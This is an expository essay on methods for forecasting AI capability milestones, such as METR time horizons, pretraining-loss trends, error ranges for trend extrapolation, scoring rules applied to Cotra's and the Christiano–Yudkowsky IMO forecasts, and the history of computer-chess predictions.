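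The full model's record is a reason for caution in both directions. The model already included feedback, yet progress was still faster than it predicted. The group found no firm explanation, so it is unclear whether the model needs stronger feedback or a different cause. When the group also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. A related model gives a much later date. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa reduced the group's approach to eight parameters in February 2026 and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Kwa made that prediction before the evidence that changed the group's mind.

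In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist questions whether automation caused the speed-up and separates the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's trend is roughly straight before and after its single speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore have come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier, when agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speed-up.

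This would change the forecast considerably, because a switch of method happens only once, while feedback continues. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that if reinforcement learning is just catching up with the scale of earlier training, it may move METR's long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. Naam's figures on real work at OpenAI also support a slower curve, at least for tasks that an agent must complete reliably.

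### A trend that changed slope

Sometimes one smooth curve may not be enough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 24 November 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's log-perplexity record for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. It fits two straight lines joined in February 2026 and leaves OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast.

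The usual theory predicts the opposite. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the finding that loss falls as a power law when developers increase a model's size, its training data or its computing power. With a floor E for the part of the text that nobody could predict, one can write

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the gap to the floor by the same percentage. With α = 0.05 that is 11%, so a gap of 0.50 falls to 0.446, then to 0.397 and then to 0.354. The steps get smaller, and if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls more slowly every year.

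To make the loss fall seven times as fast, a company has to grow its effective computing power faster, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If effective computing power had been growing threefold a year, a rate 7.1 times as high on a logarithmic scale would be more than 2,000-fold a year. No company could sustain this for long, so either the inputs changed suddenly or the earlier period was unusually slow.

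There is good evidence that progress was slow between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the loss barely moved. The loss had fallen by about 0.08 in the year or so before GPT-4, and its recent decline is only about twice as fast.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the pause in October 2025, while it was happening. OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, partly because it didn't have enough chips and partly because other methods improved models more cheaply. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the growth to resume with GPT-6. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the pause and its end largely explain the kink. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, which any alternative has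 to improve on, and criticises the METR report for leaving it out.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* broadly agrees. A footnote attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If a backlog caused the fast decline, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used it up. If AI-designed improvements take over, the decline could continue or speed up. Going from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the old one.

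The bend could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will see its loss rise from 0.91 to 1.01 per token. The figures could therefore show no progress in 2024 even if the models improved.

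This would make the earlier years look flatter than they were, but it could not produce a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Reporting the loss per byte of text would remove the problem. Scoring the same 13 models on other text would show whether the bend depends on OpenAI's code. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. This makes a real decline more plausible, but another company's models cannot confirm when OpenAI's decline sped up or by how much.

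A better fit with two lines than with one proves little by itself. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that an extra parameter can always improve the fit, for example by making the line pass exactly through the last point. A break in February 2026 also leaves few later results to back-test against. The documented pause in pretraining is stronger evidence of a real change than the improvement in fit.

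### From several shapes to a forecast

The fit alone rarely decides between shapes, so the forecaster has to reason about causes. In the first table, the quadratic curve takes 17 months, until April 2027, to rise to twice the height of the exponential, and by then it has already reached the one-month horizon. A twofold difference is within METR's error range for a single recent model, so the data might not distinguish the two curves before one of them reaches the milestone.

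The procedure is to fit every shape that has a plausible cause behind it, using the same metric, baseline and threshold. The forecaster then gives each shape a weight, writes down the reason for it, and publishes the date from each curve as well as any combined date. The weights below are only an illustration, applied to the curves from the first table:

| Shape | Reason for taking it seriously | Weight | One-month horizon |
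|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in the logarithm | AI is speeding up AI research, and skills carry over to longer tasks | 25% | April 2027 |
| Exponential | Steady doubling has survived several changes of method | 45% | September 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 400 hours | Reinforcement learning has used up its easy gains, and new methods add little | 20% | December 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling below 167 hours | The same limit takes effect earlier | 10% | Never |

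These dates can't be averaged because one of them is "never", but they still have a median. Curves that reach the milestone by April have 25% of the weight and those that reach it by September have 70%, so the median date is September 2027. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the exponential to either neighbouring curve doesn't change the median. A forecaster who gave the lower ceiling more than half the weight would have no median date, and should publish that result too.

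The reasons for the weights also show what evidence should change them. If measurements at several companies showed that AI had sped up research, after allowing for changes in method, the quadratic curve should get more weight. If companies spent much more on reinforcement learning and horizons hardly grew, the logistic curves should get more. The forecaster should name such evidence in advance and keep all the original curves on file, including those that later look wrong, so that readers can compare them with what happened.

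## Give the date an error range and write a forecast that can be scored

Weighting several curves accounts for uncertainty about the shape of the trend, but each curve still gives a single date, as if the metric would follow it exactly. Real measurements fall above and below any curve, and that alone can shift the date by years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the size of this error for technologies whose costs fall roughly exponentially. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new, worse position. Fitting a straight line by ordinary regression instead assumes that the series soon returns to the line after each deviation.

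Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. Then

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks, since τ independent shocks have a total variance of τK². The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in that average by τ.

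### From points to years

In another invented game, the best program has gained 50 Elo points a year for 15 years, with yearly shocks of 50 points, and the champion is still 400 points ahead. The central forecast is 400/50 = 8 years. The error in points is

50 × √(8 + 8²/15) = 50 × √12.3 = 175

At 50 points a year, 175 points take 3.5 years, so the forecast is 8 years plus or minus about 3.5. If the shocks are normally distributed, about one forecast in three should miss by more than 3.5 years.

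A longer record helps only up to a point:

| What the forecaster knows | Error in the 8-year forecast |
|---|---|
| The exact drift | ± 2.8 years |
| 15 years of data | ± 3.5 years |
| 5 years of data | ± 4.6 years |
| 15 years of data, with the corrections below | ± 5.0 years |

Improving the estimate of the drift requires ratings over a longer period. Recording the rating every month instead of every year would not help, because the average gain depends only on the first and last ratings.

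The range is also lopsided, because slower progress leaves more time for further shocks. Dividing points by the yearly gain only approximates the limits. The exact limits are the values of τ at which the expected rating is one standard error above or below the threshold. They are 5.3 and 12.9 years, so the milestone could easily be almost five years late but is unlikely to be more than three years early.

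The last row of the table reflects what Farmer and Lafond found in real data. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which made the squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. A forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). Together these corrections widen the error from 3.5 years to 5.

For any steady trend, the error in years is roughly the ratio of K to the yearly gain, times √(τ + τ²/m). The ratio is 1 in the invented game, and in Farmer and Lafond's data it was about 0.5 for transistors and 1.5 for solar panels.

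The transistor figure suggests that the error range for METR's trend is too narrow. In November 2025, a one-month time horizon was 1.8 years away at 131 days per doubling, and the data since 2023 covered about three years. If time horizons were as steady as transistor prices, the simple formula would give an error of about ten months in either direction. METR's 95% range for the doubling time put the earliest and latest crossing dates only nine months apart. This comparison is only an illustration, because three yearly changes are too few to estimate the shocks (the correction above requires m to exceed 3). Some of the scatter in time horizons is also measurement noise, which doesn't accumulate.

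### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that somebody finds a new method worth 200 points. The chance that none appeared in the 15 years of data is 21%, in which case the forecaster will underestimate the shocks. The chance of at least one such discovery in the next eight years is 57%. If one came in the third year, the program would catch the champion in year 4 instead of year 8.

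Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately. Several occurred in their data, so their observed errors include them, and they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring about technologies in general, but someone forecasting a single game can't use it to predict whether a new method is coming. The formula also takes the threshold and the shape of the curve as given.

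### Back-tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected price or cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For every past year with enough data, they ignored later data, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

The errors grew with time about as the corrected formula predicts, and a single distribution described them well for all the technologies together. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not significantly too optimistic or too pessimistic. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer cases. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, reduced the errors. This favors a long baseline unless the forecaster has independent evidence of a break in the trend, as with the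 arrival of reasoning models.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies had improved, which nobody could have known at the time. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They also forecast costs, whereas AI forecasters usually care about abilities.

The method can show uncertainty that a single trend line leaves out. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue, but they still gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

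A second method that gives the same date may be weaker confirmation than it looks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which relates cost to the total quantity produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

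### Trend lines against expert judgment

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked old forecasts against what happened. It tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and the technology concerned, and only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

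The events experts predicted came true most often, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. That conclusion is less secure than the one about timing, because experts choose which events to predict and may choose likely ones. Forecasts were as often too early as too late, so no standard correction applies to every date.

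New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the wider project, which the US Department of Defense commissioned. Analysts verified 310 forecasts in an early round. In a larger round in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so the method and time span still leave most of the error unexplained.

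Computing may be unusually predictable. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

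Human judgment can do better than a trend line. In CSET's comparison, the crowd of forecasters beat the projections more often than it lost to them. But experts have also made large errors. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the US were too low by roughly a factor of three.

### A back-test on AI models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of predicting the test scores of leading language models. Two methods predicted scores directly from the release date or from the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a test score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, or a combined score from several tests.

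The researchers put 38 models in order of release and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
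| Chatbot Arena Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Combined test score | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date predicted better than computing power when the forecasts used an intermediate step, perhaps because it also reflects better algorithms. But some test periods lasted only two months, and there were few leading models. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the back-test therefore gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

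They then used the Elo method for three tests of AI agents. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they forecast a score of 66% by January 2026 for agents with well-tuned tools and prompts. For RE-Bench, which covers machine learning research, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. They expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

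Progress on both tests was faster than forecast. Cotra (2026) noted in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of 39 Cybench tasks (82%) and that the best systems already scored above 1 on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench milestone came about a year before the forecast's central date but within its very wide interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because almost all their data came from models trained before the switch to reasoning models.

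### Can Cotra's forecast still be resolved?

The same January post contains Ajeya Cotra's forecast, discussed earlier, of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. The forecast gave three percentiles: 15, 24 and 40 hours. The 80th percentile, 40 hours, was only a guess at the true horizon, because Cotra expected it to be too long for METR to bound accurately.

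This forecast is much better than "the trend will continue". It specifies a source, a metric and a deadline to the minute, and its percentiles show how sure the forecaster was. But it doesn't fix the version of the task suite. Cotra knew that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that these would change the mix somewhat, but decided not to think too hard about it.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range contains all three of Cotra's percentiles, so the measurement could not have shown which part of the forecast was right. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the errors in their estimates are correlated, but METR still says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

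In March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of those 14 reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test the new guess of over 100 hours.

Cotra also questioned whether the metric would still mean much at that length. Several people can divide up a month-long project in a way that wouldn't be useful for a one-hour debugging job. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour pieces, a team of agents might handle far larger projects. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. If that is the better measure, horizons based on one person working alone could rise sharply without an equally large gain in ability.

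If Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours is still the highest reported figure on 31 December, there are two defensible ways to resolve the forecast. Taken literally, "longest horizon reported" means 16 hours, which is just above the 20th percentile, so progress was slower than the median forecast. But 16 hours is also the limit of METR's suite, so the result could count as a horizon too long for METR to bound, which is how Cotra described the 80th percentile, and progress would then have been much faster than the median forecast.

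METR could still avoid the problem by publishing a usable estimate from its newer tasks. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics, so METR has not dropped the metric. Such an estimate should probably count because Cotra expected new tasks, but someone could dispute this because the forecast doesn't say so.

A second forecast in Cotra's post has held up better so far. When Cotra made it, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 169. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named two newer models as the leaders, so the top score may now be even closer to the median. Anyone can check this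 forecast at the end of the year, unless Epoch has rescaled the index.

### The forecast in full

Cotra's percentiles divide the possible results into four ranges, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. With a few additions, the January forecast could have looked like this:

| Item | Cotra's forecast | A version that others could score |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | METR's reported horizons | METR's time horizon page, using the task suite of 14 January 2026 |
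| Metric | 50% time horizon | The central estimate of the 50% time horizon, whatever its error range |
| Thresholds | 15, 24 and about 40 hours | 15, 24 and 40 hours |
| Date | 31 December 2026, 11:59 pm Pacific time | The same, counting only estimates published by then |
| Eligible systems | Any that METR reports | Models the public can use by the deadline, working without human help under METR's usual limits |
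| If the suite changes | METR will need new tasks | Convert new estimates to the old scale, using the best model measured on both suites |
| If the suite runs out of hard tasks | The 80th percentile is too long to bound | Count the result only as being above the highest threshold METR can still measure reliably |
| If METR stops publishing | Not stated | The forecast is void |
| Probabilities | 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles | Under 15 hours 20%, 15 to 24 hours 30%, 24 to 40 hours 30%, over 40 hours 20% |
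| Judge | Not stated | A named person who did not make the forecast |

The conversion rule needs to be this specific. In METR's January revision, 24 hours on the old suite would have converted to about 27 hours on the new one using Claude Opus 4.5's results, but to 37 using GPT-5's.

The choice of fallback can also reverse the result. Naam would rather judge AI by its real work inside companies. In the rough fit to OpenAI's data, agents had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October, far below Cotra's 20th percentile. Both kinds of measurement are legitimate, but the forecaster has to pick one before seeing the results. Needing a fallback is not unusual, since Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

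Even a single number can be ambiguous. Cotra forecast that AI companies' annualised revenue would rise in 2025 from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. Cotra had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a plausible growth rate. A friend later estimated that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, which would have given $24 billion at the same growth rate. Cotra had also misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue instead of December's revenue times twelve.

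Some thresholds are exact, but nobody can observe whether they have been met. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, defined as progress at the leading company slowing by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. No company is likely to run that experiment, so a scorable version would need an indirect measure, or a panel of judges that the forecaster names in advance.

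### The Olympiad wager

Once a forecast resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a number. The two most common are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened

where p is the probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A logarithmic score of 0 is also perfect, and worse forecasts have larger negative scores, measured in bits.

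Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is also best at p = q. A rule that only counted whether the forecaster was on the right side of 50% would give the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

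A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows how the scores work. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano scored this as exactly 16% after inviting him to name a higher figure.

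In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Christiano later confirmed that the event had happened.

The table also includes a reader who answered 30% in the comments, and an early price on the prediction market Manifold, after one trader had pushed it down from 58%:

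| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Reader | 30% | 0.49 | −1.74 | −0.51 |
| Manifold | 40% | 0.36 | −1.32 | −0.74 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by exactly one bit, because he had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have beaten Yudkowsky by only about an eighth of a bit. Both men scored worse than a coin toss because both had considered a win unlikely.

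The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. If Christiano had said 1% instead of 8%, his Brier score would have worsened from 0.85 to 0.98, but his logarithmic score would have dropped from −3.64 to −6.64. A forecast of 0% would have had a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The logarithmic score therefore suits cases where overconfidence is dangerous, although a single 0% forecast can ruin an otherwise good record if the event happens.

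Even these carefully written terms led to arguments. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that people were confusing "by the end of 2025" with "before the 2025 contest", and that both men had used the looser wording early in their discussion. He wanted the stricter wording to count. Traders also disagreed about whether a newer model could qualify by winning gold on the 2024 paper. The market would resolve if either man acknowledged success, which made it clear who would judge but left the decision to the people whose forecasts were at stake.

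### How much one result reveals

One bit means a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much as Christiano's, if this were the only evidence and each forecast fully represented its author's view of AI. Several readers thought that was too much, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

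A longer series of forecasts would be better evidence of who forecasts well, but it would have to be quite long. Suppose every event has a true probability of 16%, and one forecaster always says 16% while another always says 8%. The first gains 1 bit on the second when an event happens and loses 0.13 bits when it doesn't, an average gain of 0.05 bits per question. The first forecaster's expected lead reaches one bit after about 20 questions.

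The same problem affects tests of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Cotra listed five tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, and was about 80% confident for each that AI would be able to do it by the end of 2026. If the five are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right 26% of the time.

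The wager is weak evidence about extrapolation as a method. Christiano wrote as much, and added that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. According to Cotra, all the gold-level models in 2025 failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

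The logarithmic score also shows how much depends on the missing fallback in Cotra's time horizon forecast. Suppose METR's highest reported figure stays at 16 hours until the deadline. The last column gives the score of a forecaster with no opinion, who puts 25% on each of the four ranges:

| How the judge reads the result | Probability Cotra gave it | Cotra's score | Score with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
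| The horizon is 16 hours | 30% | −1.74 | −2.00 |
| The horizon is too long to bound | 20% | −2.32 | −2.00 |
| The horizon is above 15 hours, and nothing more is known | 80% | −0.32 | −0.42 |

Cotra beats the forecaster with no opinion on the first and third readings and loses on the second. Under the rule in the fuller version of the forecast, the third reading counts, and Cotra leads there by only a tenth of a bit.

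## Chess: a steady rating trend and a milestone whose date still moved

Computer chess has several resolved forecasts, which most AI milestones still lack. For decades, people forecast when a program would beat the world champion, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in May 1997 by winning a six-game match against Garry Kasparov. Chess also has a rating list that tracked the best programs on ordinary computers for almost 40 years.

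### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had prepared the speech with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, and a journal published it under both names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The ten years ended in November 1967, 29 and a half years before Deep Blue's win.

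Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces Simon's grounds for the forecast. He cited the speed of research and recent developments, including a program that discovered proofs of theorems, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several that could handle the rudiments of chess. He warned that there were still very few successful examples. A chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the prediction, having read about the early chess program by Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw on which it was supposedly based.

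Nobody had measured how fast chess programs were improving, so there was no trend to extend. At the end of 1968, a year after the deadline, MIT's Mac Hack VI was rated 1529, about average for American tournament players. Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he retired a few years later.

The forecast is also hard to resolve if read literally. Deep Blue never became world champion, because its match against Kasparov was not for the title.

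### Levy's bet

The best-known sceptical forecast was a bet made at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had just beaten John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982).

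This threshold was far below the world champion's level, since Levy's international rating in 1978 was 2320. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In September 1978 he beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½.

In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win his bet even if it were extended by ten years, because computer chess had made no conceptual progress in two decades. He seems to have been right, since he first lost a match to a computer in December 1989, 4–0 to Deep Thought. But he played no match around the extended deadline of August 1988, and one might have been close, because in September 1988 another machine, HiTech, beat a grandmaster rated 2300, close to Levy's own level.

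Programs had kept improving without new concepts. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) put the best programs at just above 1600 on the US rating scale in 1974, around 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983, a gain of about 67 points a year. A straight line through the first and last of these ratings reaches 2500, the usual grandmaster level, in early 1988, and Fischer's 2780 in 1992. Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament in November 1988, less than a year after the line reached 2500. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, five years after the line reached Fischer's rating.

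Levy predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994, and called a challenge to the world champion only a matter of time. He did not extrapolate the rating trend. The year he made these predictions, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

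### Thompson's experiments with search depth

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs looked for the cause of the improvement. His chess machine, Belle, chose its moves by searching ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one side). In the late 1970s, Thompson played Belle in 20-game matches against copies that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the deeper versions were 241 and 168 rating points stronger, though 20 games per match are too few to show whether the two gaps differ. In a second experiment, he played every depth from four to nine plies against every other, for 300 games in total.

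One extra ply required about 5.5 times as much computation and added roughly 250 rating points, or 100 points per doubling of speed. Thompson found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000, and he left the conclusions to his readers. In a 2005 interview he recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle searched eight at the time, and he put its rating at about 2300.

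Thompson gave no date, but adding a doubling time for computing speed produces one. The table starts in 1982 and assumes that speed doubles every 18 months:

| Gain from each extra ply | Plies still needed | Doublings of speed | Champion level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 250 points | 2 | 5 | 1989 |
| Shrinking, as Thompson estimated | 4 to 5 | 10 to 12 | 1997 to 2000 |

Accounting for the shrinking gains gives a much better date, but partly because of the assumed doubling time. If speed doubled every two years, the second row would give 2002 to 2006.

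Extra speed also raises some programs' ratings more than others'. A contributor to Uski's newsgroup thread describes an experiment in which Hans Berliner compared his program HiTech with "LoTech", the same program with most of its chess knowledge removed. The two gained very differently from extra speed. Decades later, replying to jack512 in *Computer Chess Strength*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former computer champion Cray Blitz, estimated that doubling thinking time typically added 50 to 70 points, but said the gains were decreasing.

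### Kurzweil's deadline

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would be world chess champion by the end of the decade. *The virtual book revisited* (Kurzweil, 2024), a reprint of a February 1993 column, reports that when the book appeared, the leading machine, HiTech, was rated 2400 and the human champion 2800. By 1993 a newer machine from Carnegie Mellon University had reached 2600.

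Closing a 400-point gap in ten years takes only 40 points a year, which was cautious compared with Levy's figures. Deep Blue met the deadline more than two and a half years early. Extending Kurzweil's two machine ratings in a straight line would have given 1996, which was even closer to the actual date.

The starting point was wrong, however, because HiTech was no longer the strongest machine in 1990. In a November 1988 tournament, Deep Thought, also from Carnegie Mellon, had performed at 2745 on the US scale, or roughly 2650 on the international one. If Deep Thought was the newer machine in the column, much of the 200-point gain came from counting a machine that already existed when the book appeared.

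The four forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Metric | Baseline | Threshold | Trend shape | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | None | A few early programs | World champion | None | By November 1967 | 29½ years too early |
| Levy, 1968 | Match result | Any program on any computer | Beating Levy | None | Not before August 1978 | Correct, for a lower threshold |
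| Thompson, early 1980s | Rating by search depth | Belle at eight plies | Competing for the title | Shrinking gain per ply | None given | 1997 to 2000 with an assumed doubling time |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Elo rating | HiTech at 2400 | Champion's 2800 | Not stated | By the end of 1999 | Correct |

None of the four forecasts specified how powerful or expensive the computer could be.

### The Swedish rating list

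The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another on standard hardware, at the slow pace of tournament chess. The top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 3573 at the end of 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year.

The association's *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, or about 750 games per computer. That many games against evenly matched opponents give a rating accurate to within about 13 points. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) has a chart with the same shape, but it isn't independent confirmation because it also uses the Swedish ratings. Its figures up to 2019 were read off a video.

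AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the list for sudden jumps, measuring each in years of progress at the previous rate. It found no jump worth ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238. That was about 246 points more than the previous average gain of 57 points a year, which made the jump worth four years.

The association began using a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts quotes a 2013 study by Katja Grace that tried to separate the two effects. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which suggests how much the hardware contributed. Other rating lists recorded large jumps for Rybka without any change of hardware. Subtracting the 120 points leaves a gain of 183, still about two years ahead of the trend.

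The leader at the end of 2013 had a rating of 3241, only three points higher than in 2008, so the jump had not started a period of faster progress. A line rising 54 points a year from 2007 would have reached 3259, which means the list was back on its old trend within five years.

"Standard hardware" also meant different computers at different times. From 2001 to 2007, the leading programs all ran on the same type of machine and gained 38 points a year. From 2008 to 2016, they ran on its successor and gained 16 points a year. The headline figure of 54 points a year therefore includes hardware upgrades, and a forecast for a fixed computer should use a lower rate.

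The association also lowered the scale several times. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists reductions totalling about 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and another 100 in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. At 54 points a year, 100 points equals almost two years of gains. Shortly before the 2000 reduction, Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that subtracting a constant would not solve the problem, because programs shared the same strengths and weaknesses, so games between them exaggerated how much their results against people would differ. If so, the list also overstated the yearly gain against human players.

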